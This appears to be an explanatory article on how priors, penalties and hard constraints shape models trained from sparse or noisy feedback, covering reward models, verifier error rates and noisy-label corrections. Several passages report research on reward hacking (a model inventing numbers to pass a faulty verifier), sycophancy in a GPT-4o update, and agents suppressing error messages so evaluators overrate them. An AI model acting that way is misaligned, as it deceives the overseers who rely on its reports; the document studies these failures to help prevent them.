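# Constraining what learned systems output when feedback is sparse or noisy

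## What feedback leaves undecided, and how a prior or a penalty fills the gap

Much of machine learning, including most of the later training of language models, works through feedback. The system produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The scores are rarely plentiful or reliable enough to determine the right output in every case. Trainers therefore add their own assumptions, in the form of a prior on which outputs are plausible, a penalty for outputs with some unwanted property, or a ban on them. Statisticians call this regularisation, and they used it long before to fit curves to few or noisy measurements.

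### How a system learns from feedback

The policy is the trained system seen as a rule that gives each possible output or action a probability. For a language model, the output is text written in response to a prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (also called the RLHF Book) describes a standard three-stage recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Trainers first take a model that only continues text and teach it to answer questions by having it predict the words of good example answers. They then show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and use those judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to predict a score for any answer. In the last stage, the policy writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the answers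 that scored well. Trainers commonly hold the policy close to the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which this last stage started.

In mathematics and programming, a verifier can replace the reward model. A verifier is an automatic check, such as a unit test or a comparison with an answer key, that passes or fails an output.

Designers care about the true reward, which is how well an output meets their intent, but they usually cannot observe it at scale. Instead, they train the system on a proxy reward, the score from a reward model or verifier, which only approximates the true reward. To check the proxy, they can buy a small number of gold labels, which are careful, expensive judgements such as an expert's line-by-line reading of a proof.

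### Sparse, noisy and biased feedback

Feedback is sparse when most outputs are never judged. According to *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), even well-resourced projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of preference judgements. A single prompt has far more possible answers than that, so nearly every score from a reward model is an extrapolation. A verifier scores every output, but its check may cover only part of what a program does. A test suite runs a program on a handful of inputs, so a program that passes may still fail on others. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges this limit for its own "error-free" baseline.

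Random noise is error that depends on nothing about the output except whether it is good or bad. Human judgements contain plenty of it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two early projects in which annotators agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time, where coin-tossing would give 50%. (Some of that disagreement is presumably real difference in taste, which no amount of care would remove.)

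For a verifier, the effect of random noise is easy to calculate. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, write ρ⁺ for the probability that the verifier passes a wrong output and ρ⁻ for the probability that it fails a right one. A right output then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the gap between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, right outputs earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.7, but right outputs still earn more, so learning should slow down without changing direction. Experiments roughly support this. In one that Gupta and Joshi report, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But tolerance varies between models, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed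 when 30% of the rewards were wrong, which the formula does not predict.

Systematic error depends on some feature of the output, such as its format, its tone or a keyword. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Collecting more labels from that person will not help, because every label has the same bias.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random verifier errors with errors that depend on what the output contains. They trained small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, which can be checked exactly, and deliberately introduced errors into the verifier. Random errors mostly delayed learning. In other runs, the verifier accepted any output that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did mostly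 correct arithmetic, but its accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% when trained with an error-free verifier. When the word was "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and invent a number as its result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%. This collapse could happen even when the verifier made very few such errors at the start of training, because the model learned to produce the outputs that triggered them. A low measured error rate is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe to train with, unless one also knows what its errors depend on.

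The "python" run is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward. This doesn't require intent, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, and in this run bad arithmetic scored well.

Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training examples but not on new ones. An overoptimised policy can score highly on new prompts too, because the flaw is in the proxy reward itself. Overoptimisation can also be hard to detect during training. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert recalls an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that left the model validating nearly anything users told it. The training run had looked healthy on OpenAI's metrics, and the company withdrew the update three days after releasing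 it.

### Why the same feedback fits many policies

Suppose two different programs pass every test for a task. A policy earns the maximum reward whether it always writes the first, always writes the second, or picks between them at random. If the first program fails on an input the tests don't cover, the feedback won't show it. Policies also get no feedback on prompts that weren't in training, so two policies that behaved identically in training can differ in any way on those prompts.

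Different reward models can likewise fit the same feedback. When a rater prefers a short, cautious answer to a long, bold one, the choice doesn't show how much of the preference was for caution and how much for brevity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this ambiguity as basic to learning from comparisons. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested how much reward models can differ in practice. At each model size, they trained five language models from scratch, varying only the random seed, then trained five reward models from each, again varying only the seed. On held-out comparisons of text summaries, the 25 smallest reward models averaged 65.8% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, too small a spread to identify a best one. The researchers then had each reward model choose the best of 16 new outputs. At every model size, two reward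 models built from language models with different seeds chose different outputs more than half the time.

Reward models usually learn under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 3 and 1 predict a preference for A with probability 0.88, and so do scores of 103 and 101. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt therefore doesn't change how well they fit the data. This is harmless when one reward model ranks answers to one prompt, but it makes the median or minimum score across several reward models meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to combine reward models in this way, so they added a small penalty on the square of the two scores' sum. Among scores that fit the data equally well, the penalty pushes each pair towards a sum of zero, as with 1 and −1.

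When several models fit the feedback, training still selects one, even if the trainer adds no explicit assumption. The trainer may not know what implicit assumption determined the selection. For the 25 reward models, it depended on the random seed. In reinforcement learning, it depends partly on the algorithm. Lambert describes work by Shenfeld and colleagues suggesting that, among the many policies that do well on a new task, training on the policy's own outputs tends to find one near the starting model.

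### A penalty as a prior in another notation

A prior is a probability distribution that represents how plausible each answer is before anyone sees the feedback. A penalty is a term that trainers subtract from the training objective when an output has an unwanted property, or add if the objective is an error to minimise. The penalty weight, written β or λ, sets how much the penalty counts. A hard constraint is a rule that gives forbidden outputs probability zero, whatever their reward.

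A prior and a penalty are closely related, as a small example shows. Four people rate the quality of an answer on a ten-point scale. Their mean rating is 8, and individual ratings scatter around the true quality θ with variance 4. The prior, based on experience with similar answers, has mean 5 and variance 1, and both distributions are Gaussian. Bayes' rule weights the ratings and the prior by their precision, the inverse of variance. The mean of four ratings has variance 4/4 = 1, so it has the same precision as the prior, and the estimate falls halfway between 5 and 8, at 6.5. With 40 ratings and the same mean, the precision of the ratings rises to 10, and the estimate becomes (10 × 8 + 1 × 5)/11 = 7.73.

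Someone who has never heard of priors might instead look for the θ that minimises the squared error against the ratings, plus a charge for straying from 5:

Σ(yᵢ − θ)² + 4(θ − 5)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 4(θ − 8) + 4(θ − 5) = 0, and so θ = 6.5 again. The agreement is no coincidence. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of the ratings by the prior. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and for Gaussian distributions that sum is

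Σ(yᵢ − θ)²/(2 × 4) + (θ − 5)²/(2 × 1)

plus constants. Multiplying through by 8 gives the penalised formula. The weight of 4 is the noise variance divided by the prior variance, 4/1. It also has a homely reading: the prior counts for as much as four extra ratings of 5.

A different weight implies a different belief about the quality of answers in general. The table shows the belief each weight implies when the noise variance is kept at 4.

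| Penalty weight | Implied prior variance | Range that should hold 95% of answers | Estimate from 4 ratings | Estimate from 40 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | no limit | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.1 to 8.9 | 7.40 | 7.93 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.0 to 7.0 | 6.50 | 7.73 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 4.4 to 5.6 | 5.27 | 6.50 |

Anyone who picks a penalty weight, even zero, makes an assumption about the noise and about the world. As the weight grows without limit, the estimate approaches 5 whatever the ratings are, which amounts to a hard constraint. Software defaults can hide the assumption. Many programs minimise the mean squared error instead of the sum used in the formula above, so the matching weight is 1 for four ratings and 0.1 for forty. A trainer who keeps the same setting while the dataset grows tenfold has in effect made the prior ten times as strong. The calculation also doesn't test whether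 5 was a sensible centre. A prior is misspecified if it excludes the truth or gives it far too little probability.

The calculation also assumes that all the error in the ratings is random. Suppose the raters all add two points for a confident tone, and the true quality is 6. Four ratings give an estimate of 6.5, but forty give 7.73. The estimate gets worse because the calculation gives the prior less weight as ratings accumulate, on the assumption that their errors will average out, and this shared bias does not. To account for it, a trainer would have to include the bias in the noise model as an error that stays the same size however many ratings come in.

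Other penalties also correspond to priors. *Regularized Laplacian Estimation and Fast Eigenvector Approximation* (2011) explains that in regression, a penalty on the squares of the coefficients corresponds to a Gaussian prior, and a penalty on their absolute values corresponds to a double-exponential prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. In general, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the prior, so a forbidden output, which has a prior probability of zero, gets an infinite penalty.

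Minimising a penalised error with this penalty gives the posterior mode, the most probable value given the data, whereas the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the posterior mean. The two coincide for Gaussians but can differ for other distributions. Liu (2026), in *Can one regularizer reproduce posterior means at two noise levels?*, proved that for any prior confined to a bounded region, other than one that puts everything on a single point, no single penalty yields the posterior mean at two different noise levels. The resulting increase in error can be small. For a quantity that is either −1 or 1, Liu took the penalty that is exactly right at noise variance 2 and reused it at variance 3, which raised the mean squared error by about 0.0026. Gribonval and Nikolova, in *On bayesian estimation and proximity operators* (2018), showed that a penalised estimate can also be the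 posterior mean under a quite different prior from the one its penalty seems to express. Inferring a user's prior from the formula therefore requires knowing which summary of the posterior the user wanted.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The rating example concerned a single number, but a policy is a whole distribution over outputs, and a prior over its behaviour needs some measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The usual choice is the KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities, taken over samples from the first:

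KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log[P(y)/Q(y)]

KL(P‖Q) is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows quickly when P often produces outputs that are very unlikely under Q. The order of the distributions matters, so KL is not a true distance. If P splits two outputs 90/10 and Q splits them 50/50, KL(P‖Q) is 0.37 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.51. Korbak and colleagues showed that when P is the policy and Q the reference model, penalizing KL(P‖Q) makes the reference model a prior, like the guess of 5 for the ratings.

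## Measuring what the feedback misses and how often it is wrong

How much a prior should count depends on how noisy the feedback is. The rating example took the noise variance as given, but in practice trainers have to measure it. They have two people judge the same items, ask an expert to check a sample of those judgements, and work out which mistakes both checks would miss.

### Double labelling and gold labels

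The cheapest check is to ask two annotators to compare the same pairs of answers. Suppose each is right with probability p and they err independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement rate is

A = p² + (1 − p)²

which gives p = (1 + √(2A − 1))/2. If the annotators agree on 70% of pairs, each is right about 82% of the time.

With 200 pairs, the standard error of the agreement rate is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly 64% to 76%, which implies that each annotator's accuracy is between 76% and 86%. Halving the standard error takes 800 pairs.

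By the same formula, annotators in the early projects with agreement rates of 68% and 72% were right about 80% and 83% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation error between 5% and 20%, so both projects would be near the upper end of that range. Korbak and colleagues also cite rates of agreement between annotators and the researchers running a project, which were 77% in one case and 63% in another. Those rates instead measure whether the annotators were applying the standard the researchers had in mind.

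The formula overestimates accuracy when annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose that on a fifth of the pairs both annotators are misled by a confident tone and choose the worse answer, while on the rest they behave as before. Agreement rises to 76%, and the formula gives an accuracy of 86%, although their true accuracy has fallen to 65%. Replacing people with language models doesn't remove the problem. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

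Gold labels expose shared errors, because annotators who make the same mistake still disagree with the gold label. An auditor can also sort the sample by length, tone or format and compare error rates to see what the errors depend on. Rare errors are hard to find this way. An auditor who finds no error of a given kind in 200 gold labels can conclude only that its rate is probably below 1.5%. Experiments by Egashira and colleagues showed that even errors that are very rare at the start can make training collapse. For that reason, Gupta and Joshi recommend deliberately attacking a model-based verifier as well as sampling from it. Some language-model judges will approve a response consisting of a single colon, which a random sample of ordinary answers is unlikely to contain.

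In mathematics and programming, answer keys often serve as gold labels, but they contain errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, are wrong, and that 62% of a sample of database-query questions have annotation errors.

### Estimating a verifier's errors

If a verifier's false-pass rate ρ⁺ and false-fail rate ρ⁻ are known, the observed pass rate reveals how many outputs are really right:

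true success rate = (observed pass rate − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

Suppose a verifier with a false-pass rate of 10% and a false-fail rate of 30% passes 40% of a policy's outputs. The true success rate is (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.30), or 50%. A trainer who wrongly assumed a false-pass rate of 2% would get 0.38/0.68, or 56%, and couldn't detect the mistake from the pass rate alone. The pass rate exposes a problem only when it implies an impossible success rate. For example, an observed pass rate of 8% would give a negative success rate under the 10% assumption, so either the assumed rate would be too high for those outputs or the sample would be too small.

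Estimating the two rates requires gold labels on both the outputs that passed and those that failed, and it is easy to compute the wrong fraction. In 100 outputs from the example, the verifier passes 35 of the 50 right ones and fails 15, and it passes 5 of the 50 wrong ones and fails 45. The false-fail rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%. An auditor who looks only at the 60 failures will instead find that 25% of them were right, a figure that would change as the policy improved even if the verifier stayed the same. One audit in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. The checker rejected many correct answers, but calculating its false-fail rate also requires a count of the correct answers that passed.

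Gupta and Joshi collected measurements that give both rates. The last column is J, the gap in average reward between right and wrong outputs.

| Verifier | Tested on | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | Answers including deliberately corrupted ones | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

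Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in unexpected notation, while language-model judges mostly err by accepting wrong ones. Error rates also depend on the verifier's settings. In one audit, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. Unit tests tend to accept incorrect code. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a researcher's automated attacker found a patch known to be wrong that still passed the tests.

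An average error rate can also hide differences between problems and between models. One verifier, which judged answers without an answer key, rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. Its false-pass rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models producing the answers became stronger. If other verifiers behave like this, error rates measured before training will be out of date by the end. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring both rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training.

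### Correcting preference labels for an assumed flip rate

Trainers can also build an error rate into the training objective. Most work on this concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For each pair, h measures how far the policy has moved towards the preferred answer and away from the other, relative to the reference model. The logistic function σ(h) converts h into the probability that a rater prefers that answer, and the loss is ℓ(h) = −log σ(h). The loss keeps falling as h grows, so the policy can become almost certain about a preference that a rater recorded by clicking the wrong answer.

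Label smoothing is the simpler remedy. The trainer assumes that a fraction ε of labels is flipped at random and replaces the loss with

(1 − ε)ℓ(h) + εℓ(−h)

If ε is the assumed rate of flipped labels, the conservative DPO loss for a single label is lowest when the policy gives the labelled preference a probability of σ(h) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.18, training stops raising that probability once it reaches 82%. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) derives this loss as an upper bound on the loss that the assumed flip rate implies.

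Smoothing limits overconfidence but doesn't correct flipped labels. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A, but 18% of labels are flipped. Then 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18, or 75.6%, of labels favour A. Given plenty of labels, ordinary DPO would learn a 75.6% preference for A. Conservative DPO in effect applies the 18% flip rate a second time, so it would learn a preference of about 66%.

*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) proposes a loss that subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels:

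[(1 − ε)ℓ(h) − εℓ(−h)]/(1 − 2ε)

This equals the loss on clean labels when averaged over the random flips. In the example it recovers (0.756 − 0.18)/0.64 = 90%, which is the verifier formula with both error rates set to ε.

The correction reduces precision because it multiplies the variance of the training signal by 1/(1 − 2ε)². If two annotators agree at a rate A of 70%, (1 − 2ε)² equals 2A − 1, or 0.4, so the variance grows by a factor of 2.5. A trainer then needs 2.5 times as many comparisons to estimate the corrected preference as precisely as the uncorrected one. With an audit of 200 doubly labelled pairs, sampling error leaves an interval of 1.9 to 3.7 for this factor. At ε = 0.5 the divisor is zero and the labels contain no information.

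The corrected loss is also easier to overfit. On a single pair it falls without limit as h grows, because the subtracted term keeps getting larger. In *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) report that unbiased corrections also suffer from high variance, severe overfitting and negative training losses in other settings where labels give only indirect evidence. Conservative DPO is biased but stable, so it may suit a small dataset better.

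Both methods treat ε as known, so it acts as a prior on the annotators. If the true flip rate in the example were 10%, 82% of labels would favour A, and correcting for an 18% flip rate would turn this into 100%. If there were no mistakes and 75.6% of people preferred A, the same correction would report a 90% majority, shrinking a real minority from 24.4% to 10%. Double labelling can't distinguish careless errors from differences in taste, because both count as disagreement. Asking the same annotator the same question twice would help, since careless errors should vary between attempts and stable tastes should not.

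Conservative and robust DPO were built to handle randomly flipped labels, but they protect against them only partially. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports training on a safety dataset with 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels flipped. Both methods slowed the decline in performance, but it still dropped noticeably at the higher rates. The paper proposes a competing method, which did best in its own tests.

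### Training with an imperfect verifier

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured how much verifier error training can tolerate. Most use algorithms that sample a group of answers to each problem and reinforce the ones that score above the group's average. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, researchers trained Qwen3 8B, a small open model, to write short Python programs, and sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of answers. Training without inverted results reached a mean score of 0.890 on held-out problems. Inverting up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 1 point, and inverting 30% lowered it by 2 points. At 40%, performance fell substantially. The evaluation used only 90 problems, and the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points.

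Scattered errors did more damage than grouped ones at the same rate. With 10% of groups inverted, the final score was 0.883, compared with 0.884 for clean training. With 10% of individual answers inverted, it was 0.863. Inverting a group reverses the ranking of answers in one group out of ten and leaves the other nine intact. When the errors strike answers one by one, more than half of all groups of eight contain at least one. (Only two runs stand behind the 0.863, so the size of the difference is uncertain.)

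The same researchers then replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong ones. The decline looks like overoptimisation, though with one run per judge the experiment can't show exactly what the policy exploited.

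*Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether random errors only slow learning or also change where it ends. According to Gupta and Joshi, its analysis predicts that a policy eventually reaches the clean result whenever J is positive, provided nothing else restrains it. If training also penalises leaving the reference model, the errors do change where learning ends. They multiply the reward gap by J, so the trainer maximises J times the true reward minus β times the KL divergence, which has the same solution as using a perfect verifier with penalty weight β/J. At J = 0.6, the errors have the same effect as making the penalty two-thirds stronger, and longer training won't undo it. Any estimate of the right penalty weight therefore depends on the verifier used at the time.

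Labels that are wrong in the same way every time are a harder test. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training on answer keys built from a model's own wrong answers. When checked, 16.4% of these keys turned out to be right, so some earlier reports of tolerance to noise may have relied on data that was cleaner than it seemed. Gupta and Joshi report that, after re-verification, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and by 9.8 points when every key was wrong.

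Surprisingly, a wholly wrong answer key lowers the score by only ten points, and the likely reason casts doubt on much of this literature. In another study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark, since it could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so the reported tolerance to noise may not carry over to other model families.

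*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether correcting for known error rates improves training. The first method applies the success-rate formula to each reward and becomes unstable when the divisor is small. The second needs only the false-fail rate, ρ⁻. If ρ⁻ = 0.2, each pass gets a weight of 0.2 and each failure a weight of −0.8. A right output passes 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. Wrong outputs get a negative average weight, so training makes them less likely, without any division. Either correction has to come after the algorithm standardises rewards within a group, because standardising removes any shift or rescaling and would cancel an earlier correction.

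In their test with real verifiers, a rule-based checker supplied the rewards, and a small language model re-examined a random sample of its rejections to estimate the false-fail rate. Across four models, the second method raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker. Overturning rejections whenever the language model disagreed with them did worse than the uncorrected checker for three of the four models. Using a language model as the only judge did even worse, with Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy falling from 12.6% before training to 8.7% after.

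Cai and colleagues also tested both corrections with deliberately wrong error rates. The first method still worked when the assumed rates were too low but got worse when they were too high, while the second barely changed. A trainer who is unsure of the rates is therefore safer assuming low ones or using the second method. Neither method has been tested against errors that a policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi report that the second failed on keys built from a model's own mistakes, even with the true rates.

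### Evaluators who see only part of the work

A careful evaluator can still be wrong for lack of evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies feedback from people who see only part of what a system did. In one example, an agent can install software on a user's computer, and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. A log without errors could then mean either that the agent never attempted the installation or that the installation failed and the agent suppressed the message. If the evaluator thinks suppression unlikely, they score failed runs with no logged error above failed runs with a visible one, and training reinforces the suppression.

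Double labelling would make this feedback look very reliable, because a second evaluator who reads the same log will agree with the first. A gold label helps only if the person giving it can inspect the computer itself, not just read the log more closely.

In the second example, a successful installation leaves nothing in the log, and a suspicious evaluator assumes that the agent skipped it. Training then favours a setting that fills the log with detail, although the evaluator would rather not read it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, in which the policy gives up true reward to stop the evaluator from underestimating it. They call the first case deceptive inflation, in which the policy scores better by making the evaluator overestimate it more.

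They proved that, when the same behaviour always produces the same observations, a policy that maximises apparent reward but not true reward must show at least one of these faults. Apparent reward equals true reward plus the evaluator's overestimate minus the underestimate. The policy that looks best has more apparent reward and less true reward than the truly best policy, so its overestimate must be larger or its underestimate smaller.

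One remedy is to model what the evaluator believes on seeing each log. In four small simulations with known beliefs, standard training never found the best action. Training that accounted for the beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues consider one of those successes luck. In the fourth, the comparisons didn't contain the necessary information. If an evaluator thinks two hidden outcomes are equally likely, the comparisons reveal only their average value, so an average of 4 could come from values of 4 and 4 or 8 and 0. Real evaluators' beliefs are also unknown, and wrong assumptions about how people judge introduce further errors. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many easily obtained judgements from partial evidence with a few from full access, which are harder to obtain.

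### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can run several checks on an update and still miss an error they share, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that made the model excessively agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI notes that these ratings can favour agreeable answers, and believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It described this as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of each change.

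OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good before the release, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and these users liked the model. The test was poorly suited to catching the problem because, like the new reward, it relied on whether people were pleased with an answer when they read it. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who clicks thumbs-up on bad advice hasn't yet seen the consequences, so the problem is partial observation as well as bias.

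Only the least formal check, in which expert testers try each model by hand, detected anything wrong. Some of the testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the users' reactions were positive. It has since said it will add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and that testers' judgements can block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

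## Stating the constraint as a rule, a penalty or a prior

The veto that OpenAI promised its testers after the GPT-4o update works as a hard constraint, because no amount of approval from users can outweigh it. A penalty would instead subtract points for sycophancy and let OpenAI release any model whose total score was still high enough. Designers face the same choice when they constrain a policy's outputs, but they can also set a target for the average of many outputs, or build a known shape into the prior so that the system can't represent anything else.

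### Forbidding outputs

A hard constraint takes the reference model's distribution π₀, multiplies the probability of each forbidden output by 0 and of every other output by 1, and rescales the result so that the probabilities again sum to 1:

p(y) = π₀(y)b(y)/Z

Here b(y) is the 0 or 1, and Z is the probability that the reference model produces a permitted output. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never curse. (Their text prints the 0 and the 1 the wrong way round, which would produce a chatbot that always curses.)

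Suppose the reference model gives answer A 60% of the time, answer B 39%, and answer C, which contains a curse, 1%. The constraint removes C and raises A and B to 60.6% and 39.4%, so A is still about 1.5 times as likely as B. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) uses the same formula with a verifier in place of a list of curses. It points out that this distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model of any that gives only correct answers. The divergence is −log Z, where Z is the probability that the reference model's output is permitted, so it is 0.01 when Z is 99% and 4.6 when Z is 1%. A hard constraint can only remove outputs, so it can't add one that the reference model never produces. If the reference model never produces a permitted output, Z is zero and the formula has no solution.

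The simplest way to apply the constraint is to discard any output that breaks the rule and have the model try again. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, where Z is the probability that an output satisfies the rule. A rule against curses adds almost no attempts, but a rule that requires something rare adds many. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) measured how often GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, used certain words. "Amusing" appeared in about 6 texts out of 100,000, so requiring it in every text would take about 17,000 attempts per text.

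Designers can avoid these retries by blocking forbidden words as the model writes, but this gives a different distribution from discarding whole texts. Suppose a model opens with X or Y equally often, and 90% of the texts that open with X break the rule, compared with 10% of those that open with Y. Discarding whole texts leaves 5 that open with X for every 45 that open with Y, so X opens 10% of the remaining texts. Blocking a word only when it would break the rule doesn't change the opening, so X still opens half the texts, and most of those have to continue in ways that were unlikely under the original model. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, avoid this by applying the rule to the whole sequence. They start from a text that the model has written and build a simpler distribution around it, which they can condition on the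 rule exactly. They then sample from that distribution and resample to correct for the simplification. The resulting texts always satisfy the rule, and the researchers report that the texts closely follow the distribution that discarding would give.

Training can also make a policy follow the rule, though not perfectly. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that a model writing one word at a time generally can't match the filtered distribution exactly, however much fine-tuning it gets. To give each word the right probability, the model would have to account for every possible continuation and whether it breaks the rule. The paper's remedy is to train the policy to come close, then discard any outputs that still break the rule. The closer the policy gets, the fewer attempts this takes.

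### What an imperfect filter lets through

Real filters make mistakes. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs break a rule, and the filter misses 5% of violations and rejects 2% of good outputs. Of 10,000 outputs, 100 are violations, and the filter passes 5 of them. It also passes 9,702 of the 9,900 good outputs and rejects the other 198. Violations therefore fall from 1% of outputs to about 0.05% (5 in 9,707).

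The 0.05% depends on how common violations are. If users try to provoke them and half of all outputs break the rule, the same filter passes 250 violations and 4,900 good outputs, so about 5% of what it passes is forbidden. The harm from rejecting good outputs also depends on which ones the filter rejects. If it rejects them at random, the system can try again. But if it rejects anatomical terms as obscenities, a patient who asks about certain illnesses may get no answer however many times the system tries.

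The same filter is much riskier as a training signal than as a screen on a fixed model's outputs. Screening multiplies an output's probability by at most 1/Z, here a 3% increase. Rewarding the policy for passing the filter can make the violations it misses far more common, as happened with the "python" outputs in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues.

Some filters estimate a probability, which designers can use as a weight instead of converting it to a yes or no. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) weights each output by the verifier's estimate that it is correct, raised to a power α. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the model and the verifier scores them 0.9 and 0.3. Their probabilities become 75% and 25% at α = 1, and 90% and 10% at α = 2. If the verifier is calibrated, meaning that, for example, 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are correct, then α = 1 gives exactly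 the distribution Bayes' rule implies for correct answers. A larger α in effect counts the verifier's evidence more than once.

### Putting a price on violations

A penalty suits outputs that are undesirable but sometimes worth having. Suppose a trainer maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy is then

p(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z

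where r(y) is the reward and Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the trainer subtracts λ from the reward of any output that breaks a rule, that output becomes less likely, relative to permitted ones, by a factor of exp(λ/β). With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.5 the factor is 148, and a violation rate of 1% falls to about 0.007%.

That calculation assumes that violations earn no more reward than other outputs. An extra reward of 0.5 cancels the penalty, and an extra reward of 1 makes a violation 148 times more likely relative to ordinary permitted outputs. To set λ safely, a trainer needs an upper bound on the reward a violation could earn, which is hard to find when the reward model has unknown flaws. Raising λ without limit leads to a hard constraint. So does lowering β towards zero when the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, as *Whatever Remains Must Be True* explains.

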